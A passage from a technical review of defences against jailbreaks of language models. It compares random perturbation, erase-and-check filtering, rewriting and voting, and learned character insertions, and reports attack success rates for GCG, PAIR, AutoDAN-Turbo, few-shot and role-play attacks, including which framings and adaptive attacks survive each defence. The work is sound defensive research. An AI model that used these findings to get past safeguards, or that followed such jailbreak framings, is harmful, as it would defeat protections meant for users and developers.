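with L as the "Lipschitz constant" of the function. With α(0) = 0, this turns the theorem into a minimum value for q. But Lipschitz continuity limits how *fast* a function can change: it says that α(q) differs from α(0) by at most Lq. The argument needs the opposite, a guarantee that α rises by at least Lq. A fluent jailbreak that survives every alteration has α(q) = 0 for all q, which satisfies Lipschitz continuity perfectly and never produces a refusal.

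The growth condition is thus a separate assumption, and a doubtful one for refusals. It can't hold indefinitely, because α cannot exceed 1. A heavily altered prompt may also produce a confused answer where a lighter change would have produced a refusal. Lin and colleagues also use L to explain why DR-Smoothing beats SmoothLLM, arguing that the repair step adds changes and so raises L, but they neither derive nor measure L for either method. Their experiments support the weaker claim that q matters more than N, at least for GCG on Vicuna.

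### Guaranteed detection by erasing tokens

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, obtain a guarantee without assuming anything about how fragile an attack is. Their procedure, erase-and-check, relies on a safety filter, a separate model that labels a text harmful or safe. In its simplest form it works as follows:

1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
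2. Erase the last token and run the filter on what remains, then erase the last two tokens, and so on up to a chosen limit of d.
3. Label the prompt harmful if the filter flags any of these versions.

Suppose that the secret-keeping assistant receives "Who is the murderer?" followed by three junk tokens. With d = 5, the third erasure leaves exactly the plain question. If the filter flags the plain question, erase-and-check must flag the attacked prompt too, whatever the three tokens were. In general, for a request P and a suffix A of at most d tokens,

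Pr(erase-and-check flags P + A) ≥ Pr(the filter flags P).

The defender can therefore measure the guarantee on plain harmful requests, without building any attacks. Kumar and colleagues used requests from AdvBench, the dataset behind the original GCG attacks. A filter made by prompting Llama 2 flagged 92% of them, and a small classifier they trained, based on DistilBERT, flagged all 120 test requests. These rates are lower bounds on detection for any suffix within the length limit, even if the attacker knows the defence. The classifier may do worse on unfamiliar requests, however, because it was trained on 400 others from the same repetitive dataset. With either filter, the procedure also labelled at least 97% of safe prompts correctly, although these were easy cases, such as a question about how solar energy works.

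Kumar and colleagues also show why a majority vote would weaken the guarantee. A ten-token suffix contaminates the full prompt and the nine versions from which the procedure has erased only part of the suffix. In the worst case, the filter calls all ten safe. Under a majority rule, these count as ten votes for "safe", so the defender can certify suffixes of at most d/2 tokens. Under the "any" rule, one clean version is enough to flag the prompt, so the limit is d tokens.

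Erasing from the end catches only suffixes. If the attacker can insert a block of text anywhere, the procedure must try every starting point, and the number of checks grows with prompt length times d. If the attacker can scatter single tokens, it must try erasing every subset of up to d tokens. A 14-token prompt has 6,476 versions with up to six tokens missing, and a 40-token prompt has about 4.6 million. Checking for six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt, even on short prompts with the fast classifier.

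Two variants need less computation but give up the guarantee. The first checks a random selection of the erased prompts. When the classifier was run on only the full prompt, 20-token GCG suffixes built against it got every harmful request through. Checking 30% of the erased prompts as well restored detection to above 90%. The second variant removes tokens one at a time, each time choosing the token whose removal most increases the classifier's harm score. It detected more than 94% of attacks after nine removals and mislabelled fewer than 4% of safe prompts.

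These figures all describe the filter. Erase-and-check does not use the protected model to refuse, so a user whose prompt it flags would see a refusal the developer wrote in advance. The certificate also covers only additions of up to d tokens, and only when the attack leaves the request intact, which excludes most prompt-level attacks. Erase-and-check may still stop some of these attacks. In tests by Lin and colleagues on Vicuna, it cut PAIR's success rate from 98% to 6% and AutoDAN-Turbo's from 80% to 37%, but the model's accuracy on ordinary instructions fell from 38% to 19%.

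## Why random changes often bring no refusal

Voting over altered copies of a prompt helps only if the model tends to refuse individual copies, and later tests of SmoothLLM suggest that for many jailbreaks it doesn't. In 2026, Lin and colleagues compared their own noise-based detector with SmoothLLM on three open models, using the attacks GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN-Turbo, random search and I-FSJ. Random search combines a written prompt with a suffix and improves the suffix by trying random replacements for a few neighbouring tokens. I-FSJ is a few-shot attack that adds example exchanges to the prompt. Each cell gives the ASR in per cent, first without a defence and then with SmoothLLM.

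| Attack | Vicuna-13B | Llama 2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 80 → 4 | 3 → 0 | 19 → 12 |
| PAIR | 69 → 55 | 0 → 0 | 31 → 25 |
| Random search | 89 → 68 | 90 → 0 | 85 → 72 |
| Few-shot (I-FSJ) | 95 → 55 | 98 → 84 | 91 → 60 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 75 → 52 | 31 → 24 | 60 → 53 |

The original claims for SmoothLLM roughly hold for GCG on Vicuna, where 4% of attempts still succeeded, compared with under 1% in the first tests. On Qwen2.5, a newer model, SmoothLLM stopped only about a third of the GCG attacks that had worked. It nearly halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna in the original tests, but here it cut the rate by only a fifth. Robey and colleagues also reported near-zero success for random search. The Llama 2 result agrees, but on Vicuna-13B random search still succeeded in 68% of attempts.

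Lin and colleagues may have reused earlier prompts or results, because their SmoothLLM figures for GCG, PAIR and random search on Vicuna and Llama 2 exactly match those in *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024). All four developers of SmoothLLM co-wrote *JailbreakBench*. The weak results for PAIR and random search on Vicuna therefore don't come only from researchers promoting a rival defence, whereas the evidence on Qwen2.5, the few-shot attack and AutoDAN-Turbo does.

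In the DR-Smoothing paper, also from 2026, Lin and colleagues found that SmoothLLM cut the success rate of GCG on the smaller Vicuna-7B from 95% to 9%, PAIR from 98% to 52%, and AutoDAN-Turbo from 80% to 52%. On GPT-3.5, it cut PAIR's success rate from 56% to 34%, whereas Robey and colleagues had measured a fall from 76% to 12%. Differences in requests, attack prompts and judges could all contribute to that gap. Both 2026 comparisons mainly use prompts built against undefended models, and Chao and colleagues point out that such prompts give only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

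### Fluent attacks stay readable

A fluent jailbreak still makes sense after a few typing errors. If a reader gets the detective-novel assistant to name the butler by asking it to play a retired inspector, the same request will probably still work with "inspector" changed to "insp%ctor".

An experiment in the appendix of the DR-Smoothing paper separates this effect from others. Lin and colleagues altered prompts at q = 10%, with ten copies each, and compared changes to characters with changes to whole words:

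| Attack | No defence | Character changes | Word changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 95 | 3 to 10 | 17 to 26 |
| PAIR | 98 | 72 to 78 | 50 to 60 |

Character changes worked far better against GCG, and word changes worked better against PAIR. This makes sense if PAIR depends on meaning, because deleting or replacing a word can remove part of the story, whereas misspelling it usually doesn't. But even random word changes left at least half of the PAIR attacks working. The character results for PAIR are also much worse than the 52% in the paper's main comparison, perhaps because the settings differed.

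The random-search results fit the same explanation. That attack combines a written prompt with a suffix, and on a weakly guarded model such as Vicuna the written prompt may be enough by itself. On Llama 2, where SmoothLLM reduced the attack's success rate from 90% to zero, the suffix was probably essential. This explanation holds without assuming that Vicuna tolerates damaged suffixes, which would be hard to reconcile with the GCG results.

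The few-shot attack is harder to explain. On Llama 2, SmoothLLM barely affected it but completely stopped random search. This may be because damaging some of the examples leaves others for the model to follow. However, RESTA, the defence from *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, complicates this explanation, because it cut the same attack's success rate from 98% to 15% by adding random noise to embeddings instead of changing characters. The attack is therefore fairly resistant to random character changes, but not to all random changes.

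### Strong changes cause confusion

A defender whose small changes fail could make larger ones, but Robey and colleagues had already seen confused replies when they did this. In the DR-Smoothing paper, Lin and colleagues argue that a prompt full of random characters is unlike anything in the model's training data, so the model's response is unpredictable. They overstate this argument by applying it to SmoothLLM's altered prompts in general. The internet text that models learn from contains plenty of spelling mistakes, and the GCG results show that models can often read a lightly damaged request well enough to refuse it. The argument is more convincing for heavily damaged prompts.

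The noise map that Lin and colleagues made for their detector shows the limit more directly. Its range from −30 to +30 contains 1,201 noise strengths, and scanning them for one prompt took about an hour on a graphics card. (They label the strength as a squared length, which can't be negative, so the sign presumably gives the direction of the change.)

At noise strengths above about 20, benign prompts produced gibberish too, so a nonsensical reply is little evidence that the prompt was an attack. This also limits how far a defender can raise the noise, since too much destroys the request along with the jailbreak.

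### Changes often land in unhelpful places

Lin and colleagues also varied where they added the noise. They compared four choices of token:

- the last token of the prompt;
- tokens from the three words that another language model considered most harmful;
- tokens that set up the fictional story;
- tokens chosen at random.

Noise in the last token produced refusals most often. Noise in the story tokens did slightly better than noise in the harmful words, which did about as well as noise in random tokens. This counts against the idea that a jailbreak depends on a few suspicious words, since a defence that found those words and added noise to them would gain almost nothing over one that picked tokens at random.

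The researchers explain the result by saying that the final token summarises everything before it. This is not quite right for noise in an embedding, because the model has not yet combined the tokens at that stage. It is more accurate to say that the model builds up a summary at the final token's position in later layers, so noise added at that position feeds straight into the summary. This would fit Zhao and colleagues' finding that the harm signal appears mainly at the last token of the request.

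Random character changes rarely concentrate on that spot. In the original SmoothLLM tests, the average attacked prompt for Llama 2 had 168 characters, so q = 5% changes eight of them. If the last word has six letters, eight random swaps change at least one of those letters about 26% of the time, while a patch of eight neighbouring characters does so only about 4% of the time. Misspelling the last word may not have the same effect as adding noise to its embedding, so these figures only illustrate how often random changes would reach the place that worked best in the map. A patch can also miss a GCG suffix completely, which may be why patches were the least effective of the three character changes against GCG.

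Lin and colleagues saw no visible difference between changing one dimension (one of the numbers in the embedding) and changing another, and changing 5, 10 or 20 worked no better than changing one. The layer they changed mattered a great deal. When they added noise to the model's internal values instead of the embedding, they needed very strong noise and rarely got a refusal, and refusals became rarer the deeper the layer. They suggest that noise added early has more layers to spread through. They also found that changing the text itself was less effective than changing the embedding, and that its strength was harder to control.

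### More noise does not steadily bring more refusals

Refusals and unaffected answers were interleaved in the noise map, so a defender can't simply find a noise strength that produces refusals and stay near it.

Part of this pattern could come from the variability between repeated runs that *The Instability of Safety* measured. Scanning each strength several times would show which bands are stable. Lin and colleagues also illustrate the map with two example prompts per attack, so it is better evidence that interleaving happens than of how wide the bands usually are.

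The map can be consistent with the DR-Smoothing results, in which ASR fell as q rose, both for GCG with character changes and for PAIR with word changes. If the refusing bands are in different places for different prompts, the average over many prompts can change smoothly even though no single prompt does. Raising q may then increase refusals overall while losing some that a smaller change would have produced.

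Lin and colleagues also plotted a random sample of jailbreak prompts before and after DR-Smoothing altered and repaired them. Prompts moved noticeably less when the defence succeeded than when it failed. The sample is small and the movement includes the effect of the repair step, but the result does not support the idea that moving a prompt further makes a refusal more likely.

A majority vote is especially likely to fail when refusals are scattered. Suppose that a fifth of the random changes to a jailbreak prompt produce a refusal and the rest leave the harmful answer intact. With ten copies, there is an 89% chance that at least one is refused, but only a 3% chance that five or more are. SmoothLLM, which uses a majority vote, would therefore usually return a harmful answer even though at least one copy was refused.

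### What a suffix does to the refusal signal

These experiments show which changes work but not what happens inside the model. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) offer an account of this for GCG-style suffixes in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. To find the refusal direction, they ran a model on harmful and harmless requests, averaged its internal values for each group, and subtracted one average from the other. They repeated this across layers and token positions and kept the direction that best controlled refusals. The method worked in all 13 open chat models they tried, which had up to 72 billion parameters.

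They then took a suffix that reliably jailbroke Qwen 1.8B, a small chat model, and ran 128 harmful requests in three versions:

1. With no suffix, the refusal signal at the last token was very high.
2. With a random suffix of the same length, it stayed high.
3. With the jailbreak suffix, it fell to about the level of a harmless request.

The random suffix didn't suppress the refusal signal, so unreadable text after a request isn't enough to do so, and the model must be responding to something particular about the optimised suffix. Arditi and colleagues traced the effect to attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one token to another. The eight heads that contributed most to the refusal signal normally drew on the harmful request. With the optimised suffix added, they drew mostly on the suffix and contributed much less to the signal.

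This suggests why random changes can restore refusals against GCG. If the changes damage the suffix enough to make it resemble a random string, the heads should attend to the request again, which is still there in plain words, and the refusal signal should recover. Arditi and colleagues did not test partly damaged suffixes, so their results don't show how much damage is needed. A fluent jailbreak may not contain a plain request for the heads to attend to.

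Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their suffix analysis covers only one model and one suffix, and that the direction might represent something like harm or danger instead of refusal itself. Later findings by Wollschläger, Zhao and Chua support this caution. Since different attacks suppress different signals, a random change that restores one signal might work against some attacks but not others.

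### Some models have more refusals to fall back on

The same defence probably did so much better on Llama 2 than on Qwen2.5 partly because Llama 2 refuses far more prompts of all kinds. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) took 2,000 prompts from benchmarks that test for needless refusals and generated five rewordings of each. They kept only prompts that their safety classifiers placed in a middle range, and gave every model a fixed safety instruction. Llama 2 7B refused 59% of the prompts and Qwen2.5 7B refused 2%.

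Llama 2 is therefore more likely to refuse an altered jailbreak, whether or not it has recognised the original harm. Lin and colleagues' search for suitable noise is consistent with this, as its random stage needed an average of about three tries on Llama 2 and 18 on Qwen2.5 to reach its final detection rate. But the few-shot attack mostly survived SmoothLLM on Llama 2, so a general readiness to refuse isn't always enough.

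Qwen2.5 might also have no refusal to restore for some requests, because it would answer them even without a jailbreak. Arditi and colleagues report that, among older models, Qwen 7B complied with 7% of plain harmful requests and Llama 2 7B with none. But this can't account for most of the GCG attacks that got past SmoothLLM on Qwen2.5. When Lin and colleagues repaired the altered copies before the model answered them, the ASR fell to between 1% and 3%, compared with 12% for SmoothLLM. The model could therefore give a harmless reply to most of those prompts, but random character changes didn't produce one.

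Models also differ in how consistently they treat similar prompts. Anonto and colleagues compared each refused prompt with the five most similar prompts that the model had answered, and scored how differently the model processed them. Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B both refused just under 5% of the prompts, but by the researchers' threshold, 41% of Mistral's refusals were inconsistent with nearby answers, compared with 0.4% of Qwen3's. The score is hard to interpret because it rises as the wording of two prompts diverges, even though treating nearly identical prompts differently is surely more inconsistent. The more useful finding is that models refuse some harmless prompts while answering close rewordings of them, so the boundary between answering and refusing, which a perturbation has to cross, is uneven even without an attacker.

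### Changes can also remove a refusal

Because the refusal boundary is uneven, a defence that alters every prompt can lead the model to answer plain harmful requests it would otherwise have refused. Reš and colleagues saw this happen occasionally, and Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, measured a similar effect on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

Heverin started with about 65 requests per model for ransomware messages, code that records keystrokes, and other malicious material. Both models had refused all of them. He reworded each request 25 times by giving the model a role, changing the amount of detail, adding restrictions, or making the request hypothetical or more abstract. He then labelled about 1,600 replies per model by hand as refusals, partial answers or full answers.

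| Result | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded prompts refused | 95.6% | 94.7% |
| Partial answers | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| Full answers | 3.4% | 3.6% |
| Original requests with at least one non-refusal | 27.7% | 31.8% |

Heverin warns against testing a model with one prompt because of the result in the last row. Although the overall refusal rate was high, close to a third of the requests had at least one rewording that got an answer. That share depends on the number of rewordings, since each one is another chance to get an answer. The answers were concentrated in a minority of requests, which lost their refusal in about one rewording out of six. If every request had been equally vulnerable, the overall rates would imply at least one answer for 67% of the requests on GPT-4o and 74% on GPT-4.1.

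Whether the models answered depended more on what the user asked for than on the type of rewording Heverin used, which had only a weak effect. GPT-4o partly or fully answered requests for ransomware text in 16% of cases and GPT-4.1 did so in 24%, but neither model answered any request for malware code, even partly.

Some of these failures may be less serious than the label implies. Heverin describes the rewordings as preserving the meaning, but a request for a high-level, non-operational description is milder than the original, and a partial answer to it could be appropriate. He checked that the models refused the original requests but doesn't report repeating each one 25 times, so some of the flips might have happened without any rewording. Heverin, who worked alone and calls the study exploratory, reworded the requests deliberately, so random typing errors might remove refusals more or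 less often.

Voting gives considerable protection against this kind of loss. If each of ten altered copies independently has a one in six chance of losing the refusal, more than half will lose it only about 0.2% of the time. A majority vote discards scattered answers to a plain harmful request, just as it discards scattered refusals of a jailbreak.

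## Rewriting and repairing the prompt

Random character changes make a request harder to read but leave most of the fictional story around it intact. A defender can instead ask a language model to rewrite the whole prompt and send only the rewrite to the protected model. The rewriting model produces fluent text, so it is unlikely to copy a GCG suffix exactly. It may also drop the fictional story, especially if the defender asks for a summary. The protected model then receives a readable request, which is closer to the prompts its developers trained it to refuse.

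But a faithful rewrite can also preserve a fluent jailbreak. If an attacker asks the detective-novel assistant to play a retired inspector, the paraphrase will still contain the inspector and a reason to name the murderer. Rewriting restores a refusal only if it removes something the attack depends on and keeps enough of the request for the model to recognise it.

### A single paraphrase

The idea goes back to *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* by Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023). They had GPT-3.5 paraphrase each prompt once and passed the result to one of three open models with 7 billion parameters. The attacks used 20-token GCG suffixes built against Vicuna and Guanaco. The table gives the percentage of requests that got a harmful answer.

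| Model | Plain request | With suffix | With suffix, then paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 5 | 79 | 5 |
| Guanaco | 31 | 96 | 33 |
| Alpaca | 95 | 96 | 88 |

Paraphrasing removed almost all of the adversarial suffix's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. But it could only restore refusals that a model would have given without the suffix, and Alpaca rarely refused even then. Alpaca's small improvement came from the paraphrasing model, GPT-3.5, which sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful prompt and returned an apology instead. Part of the protection can therefore come from the paraphrasing model's safety training.

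Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tried 100 plain harmful requests up to five times each and counted a request as successful if any try worked. The success rate was 58% on Vicuna, 7% on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude Sonnet 4, so a rewrite that exposes the plain request should help much more on the two newer models. The Vicuna rate is far above the 5% that Jain and colleagues found, partly because each request had up to five chances.

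On GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, templates that told the model to play an unrestricted persona succeeded for at most 1% of requests, less often than the plain requests did. Removing such a template might therefore lead the model to answer a request it would otherwise have refused, although the difference is only a few requests in a hundred.

Jain and colleagues also tested randomly splitting words into smaller tokens than usual, which leaves the wording unchanged. At the setting that worked best on Vicuna, this cut GCG's success rate from 79% to 52%, but the success rate of plain harmful requests rose from 6% to 11%. They suggest that models are worse at refusing text with unusual tokens. Because the splitting also seems to have weakened some refusals, the result supports giving the model ordinary text.

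### Seven rewrites and a vote

Ji, Hou and colleagues combined rewriting with voting in SemanticSmooth, which they present in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*. All four developers of SmoothLLM are among the co-authors. SemanticSmooth works as follows:

1. It makes ten copies of the prompt and picks one of seven operations for each, either uniformly at random or with a trained selector.
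2. The protected model carries out the chosen operation on each copy.
3. The same model answers each rewritten copy as a new prompt.
4. A judge, GPT-3.5 in these tests, labels the replies, and SemanticSmooth votes and chooses one as SmoothLLM does.

The researchers also tried each operation alone, still with ten copies and a vote. The table gives the ASR on Vicuna-13B in per cent. Without a defence, the ASR was 97% for GCG and 94% for PAIR.

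| Operation | What the model does to the prompt | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | Corrects typing and grammar errors | 17 | 57 |
| Tense | Puts all verbs in the past tense | 23 | 53 |
| Synonyms | Replaces verbs and nouns with similar words | 12 | 51 |
| Translation | Rewrites the prompt in French | 11 | 49 |
| Paraphrase | Says the same thing in other words | 15 | 44 |
| Format | Rearranges the prompt under headings | 7 | 31 |
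| Summary | Shortens the prompt | 5 | 27 |

Most of the operations did little better against PAIR than SmoothLLM's swap changes, which left a rate of 50% in the same test. Voting over ten paraphrases did no better than a single paraphrase by GPT-3.5, which left 42%. Summarising and reformatting worked much better, probably because they can separate the request from its story. In one example from the paper, the summary of a PAIR prompt left out the sentences that made a crime legal in a fictional world but kept the forbidden task in plain words.

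Another example in the paper shows how much the choice of operation can affect refusals. A PAIR prompt presented a harmful question as part of a detective's investigation. Vicuna refused the summary and the reformatted version but answered the other five rewrites, including a paraphrase that kept the detective, the suspicious death and the reason for asking. If each operation always had the same effect on this prompt, using only summaries would block the attack every time, whereas choosing uniformly among the seven operations would give α = 2/7, and a vote over ten copies would then block it at most 13% of the time.

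Of 100 Vicuna paraphrases of GCG prompts that Ji and colleagues examined, only 17 had dropped the suffix. In the other 83, Vicuna had turned the nonsense into a readable instruction, such as using a cheerful tone or writing in the style of a code test. Paraphrasing still stopped most GCG attacks, so the attack seems to need the suffix's exact tokens, and stating its apparent meaning is rarely enough.

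### Training the choice of operation

The trained selector is a small network that reads the prompt and gives a probability for each operation. Let J be 1 if the model answers a rewritten jailbreak and −1 if it refuses, and let C be 1 if the model answers a rewritten benign prompt correctly and −1 if it doesn't. Training maximises

E[−J] + E[C],

where E is the average over training prompts and over the operations the selector picks. The reward depends on single copies, so the vote plays no part in training.

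The selector learned to favour summaries and reformatting for jailbreaks, and spelling and tense changes for benign prompts. It therefore works partly as an attack detector, heavily rewriting suspicious prompts and leaving most others nearly unchanged.

The researchers trained it on 50 GCG prompts, 50 PAIR prompts and 50 benign instructions, all different from the test prompts but of the same types. The published tests also covered attacks absent from training, including random search and DAN, a collection of handwritten jailbreaks. The table again gives the ASR on Vicuna-13B.

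| Attack | In training? | No defence | Uniform choice | Summaries only | Trained choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Yes | 97 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| PAIR | Yes | 94 | 47 | 27 | 22 |
| Random search | No | 95 | 47 | 32 | 29 |
| DAN | No | 43 | 23 | 14 | 10 |

The selector also helped against the unfamiliar attacks, so it had not simply memorised what GCG and PAIR prompts look like. However, summarising every prompt protected nearly as well without any training. The selector's main advantage was on ordinary requests. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's replies with those of a reference model, Vicuna won 87% of comparisons without a defence, 84% with the trained selector and 63% with summaries only.

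### Damaging the prompt before repairing it

DR-Smoothing, the defence by Lin and colleagues, adds random damage before the rewrite:

1. **Disrupt.** It makes several copies of the prompt and randomly changes characters or words in each.
2. **Repair.** It rewrites each damaged copy using one of SemanticSmooth's seven operations.
3. **Query.** The protected model answers each repaired copy.
4. **Vote.** A judge labels the replies, and the majority decides whether to accept or refuse the prompt.

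Lin and colleagues argue that the repair doesn't undo the damage, because the damage affects a few words, whereas the rewrite rephrases the whole prompt.

They illustrate the process with a request for a letter to a friend, all in lowercase, asking them to vote. In one copy, the disruption seems to have deleted "all", "ask" and "them". Vicuna's reply to that copy still urged the friend to vote but used capital letters. The repair turned the damaged copy into a request for a message "using only lowercase letters" that encouraged the friend to take part in the voting, and Vicuna's reply to this version was in lowercase.

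Under Lin and colleagues' rule for the final response, this user wouldn't receive either reply. DR-Smoothing answers the original prompt if the vote accepts it, and returns a reply to a repaired copy only if the vote refuses. This protects ordinary users from clumsy rewrites, but it also means a jailbreak that passes the vote reaches the model unaltered.

The next table compares the defences' ASR in per cent. Both rewriting methods use a trained selector, and the Vicuna model is the 7-billion-parameter version.

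| Attack and model | No defence | SmoothLLM | SemanticSmooth | DR-Smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Vicuna | 98 | 52 | 22 | 20 |
| PAIR, GPT-3.5 | 56 | 34 | 24 | 12 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo, Vicuna | 80 | 52 | 44 | 38 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo, Qwen2.5 | 60 | 53 | 46 | 38 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo, Llama 2 | 31 | 24 | 6 | 1 |

DR-Smoothing did best in every row, but 38% of AutoDAN-Turbo attacks still worked on Vicuna and Qwen2.5. On Qwen2.5, the defence stopped little more than a third of the attacks that had worked without it.

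Rewriting also makes the defence slower, because with ten copies the protected model has to write ten new prompts as well as ten replies. On a single graphics card, Ji and colleagues measured 51 seconds per GCG prompt for SemanticSmooth, compared with 8 for SmoothLLM and 0.7 without a defence. Running four cards in parallel reduced SemanticSmooth's time to 3.4 seconds. Lin and colleagues report only 7.7 seconds for DR-Smoothing with ten copies, and 0.7 for a single query. Ten queries run one after another would take 7 seconds, leaving less than a tenth of a second to repair each copy, so they may have run some of the work in parallel or left it out of the measurement.

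### Where the improvement comes from

Lin and colleagues tested both rewriting methods with and without a trained selector, which makes it possible to separate the contributions. For PAIR on Vicuna, the ASR was:

| | Uniform choice | Trained choice |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting only (SemanticSmooth) | 42 | 22 |
| Damage, then rewriting (DR-Smoothing) | 36 | 20 |

Rewriting with a uniform choice had already cut the rate from 98% to 42%. Training the choice cut it to 22%, and adding the damage cut it only to 20%. Every PAIR figure in the comparison is an even percentage, which is consistent with a test set of 50 prompts. If so, the last improvement is a single prompt.

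The damage mattered more in some other tests. For PAIR on GPT-3.5, training alone cut the rate from 28% to 24%, and adding damage halved it to 12%. For AutoDAN-Turbo on Qwen2.5, damage left the rate at 52% when operations were chosen uniformly, but cut it from 46% to 38% when a trained selector chose them. The selector may have learned which operations work best on damaged text, though Lin and colleagues did not test this.

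The paper's ablation removes the repair step to measure its effect but keeps the damage step, and it covers only the GCG attack. The table adds the missing comparison, rewriting without damage, using the paper's main results for SemanticSmooth.

| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Damage only | Rewriting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 95.2 | 8.6 | 7.2 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Llama 2 | 49.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
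| Qwen2.5 | 19.4 | 12.0 | 10.3 | 2.4 | 1.0 |

On Qwen2.5, damaging the prompt and then repairing it gave a rate of 1.0%, compared with 10.3% for damage alone and 2.4% for rewriting alone. The ablation shows that repair helps, but it provides much less evidence that the prompt needs to be damaged first.

It is also unclear how similar the attacks were to those used to train DR-Smoothing's selector. Lin and colleagues describe the training data only as a mixture of jailbreak and benign prompts. If they used the same attack types as SemanticSmooth, AutoDAN-Turbo would be a fairer test than PAIR. On Vicuna, training helped less against AutoDAN-Turbo, cutting DR-Smoothing's rate from 51% to 38%, compared with 36% to 20% for PAIR. On GPT-3.5, however, training helped SemanticSmooth much more against AutoDAN-Turbo than against PAIR, so these results don't settle whether similarity to the training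 data made the difference.

### Attacks on the defended model

An attacker who knows that the prompt will be rewritten can target the rewriting model and try to control its output. Jain and colleagues used GCG's optimiser to find a string that made a paraphrasing model, Llama 2, reproduce a chosen ten-token adversarial string exactly. The attack required access to the paraphraser's weights, and they expect it to be much harder without that access.

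PAIR needs no such access. When Lin and colleagues ran it directly against DR-Smoothing with a trained selector, its success rate rose from 20% to 22% on Vicuna and from 12% to 16% on GPT-3.5. Against SmoothLLM, it rose from 52% to 60% on Vicuna and from 34% to 40% on GPT-3.5.

Ji and colleagues found larger increases. On Vicuna-13B, adaptive PAIR succeeded in 36% of attempts against SemanticSmooth with a trained selector, up from 22% for prompts built against the undefended model. With paraphrasing alone, the rate rose from 44% to 67%, compared with 75% for PAIR run against the undefended model in the same test. Paraphrasing therefore gave little protection once PAIR could revise its prompts against it. PAIR was not designed to exploit a rewriting step, and neither paper tests an attack that looks for framings that survive a summary, so the adaptive results may still overstate how well these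 defences work.

### Tests on newer models

Nearly all of these experiments use models that were already old by 2026. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested SemanticSmooth on six newer open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. They used 100 fluent jailbreaks, mostly from public sources such as Reddit and GitHub, and did not adapt them to the defence. With no defence in place, four of the models refused every prompt.

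Rewriting did not help on the two vulnerable models. The attack success rate rose from 24% to 32% on Microsoft's Phi-4 and from 56% to 62.5% on IBM's Granite 4.1. The average across all six models rose from 13.3% to 16%. Pratap and colleagues had predicted that faithful rewrites would pass the harmful intent on to the model.

The increases are weak evidence that rewriting makes a model less safe, because with 100 undefended and 200 defended conversations per model, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. But the results are hard to reconcile with a large benefit like the one on Vicuna, where choosing operations uniformly had roughly halved the success of DAN prompts. Pratap and colleagues list seven rewritten copies in their settings but no trained selector, so the trained version might do better.

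The prompts may explain part of the difference. PAIR tunes each prompt to one model, and a rewrite can spoil that tuning. Jailbreaks that people share spread because they work for others too, so they may depend less on exact wording. Newer models may also rewrite prompts more faithfully, which is a disadvantage when the aim is to remove the attacker's framing.

Pratap and colleagues also tested Self-Denoised Smoothing, which resembles DR-Smoothing. It hides 30% of the tokens, asks the protected model to fill in the gaps, and votes over seven copies. The ASR fell from 56% to 28% on Granite but rose from 24% to 36% on Phi-4. They argue that the visible part of a role-play prompt almost determines the missing part, so the model rebuilds the attack. This may explain the result on Phi-4, but not why the same repair halved the ASR on Granite.

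Some effective attacks barely feature in this evidence. Luo and Han tested two that hide the request in a structured format, one of them a code-completion task. Within 36 tries, these attacks succeeded for 97% and 98% of requests on GPT-4o, compared with 8% for plain requests. Summarizing such a prompt might expose the hidden request, or it might keep the disguise as part of the task. Lin and colleagues did not test DR-Smoothing against this kind of attack.

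## Learned insertions and learned defensive text

Rewriting takes extra model calls for every prompt. A defender can instead do the heavy computation once, in advance, by searching for a single change that makes a model refuse many different jailbreak prompts. The defender then applies that change to every prompt users send, and the model answers each one only once. The change might be a rule for inserting stray characters or a fixed piece of text placed before or after the prompt.

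### Evolving a rule for inserting characters

Petr Kaška developed the insertion rule behind AlcaTRAz in his master's thesis at Brno University of Technology, *A Novel Defense Method against Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models* (2026), and described it in a student conference paper, *Evolving Robust Defenses*. His supervisor, Jakub Reš, is the first author of the AlcaTRAz paper, so the three documents describe one project and are not independent tests.

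A rule specifies anchor positions in the prompt, the symbols to insert there, and one of three operations. If the anchor is the fourth word of "Who is the murderer in this novel?" and the symbol is #, the operations give:

| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| Prefix | Who is the #murderer in this novel? |
| Suffix | Who is the murderer# in this novel? |
| Wrap | Who is the #murderer# in this novel? |

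Genetic programming finds the rule by trial and selection:

1. It applies each candidate rule to a set of jailbreak prompts and sends the results to a model.
2. A judge model scores each reply from 0 for a refusal to 10 for full compliance.
3. Each rule gets a fitness score, which is better when the replies are less harmful and the prompts grow less.
4. The program combines parts of different rules, makes random alterations, and tests the new rules in the same way.
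5. When the search ends, the defender keeps one rule and applies it to every prompt without further changes.

The fitness score doesn't include replies to benign prompts. The search protects ordinary users only indirectly, by discouraging long insertions.

Kaška tested the final rule with 22 types of attack on 33 open-weight models. The requests came from CySecBench, a set of cybersecurity prompts, and Alpaca, a set of general instructions. The average harm score fell from 6.65 to 4.49. The table shows the percentage of replies in each range, with the middle row found by subtraction.

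| Harm score | No defence | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 (refusals and near-refusals) | 6.1 | 50.1 |
| 3–7 | 44.1 | 23.0 |
| 8–10 (highly compliant) | 49.8 | 26.9 |

This is a large change for a few added symbols, but the model still did not refuse about half of the malicious prompts, and it gave highly compliant replies to more than a quarter. The rule roughly halved the number of replies in both the middle and top ranges, so much of the increase in refusals came from prompts that had only partly worked without it.

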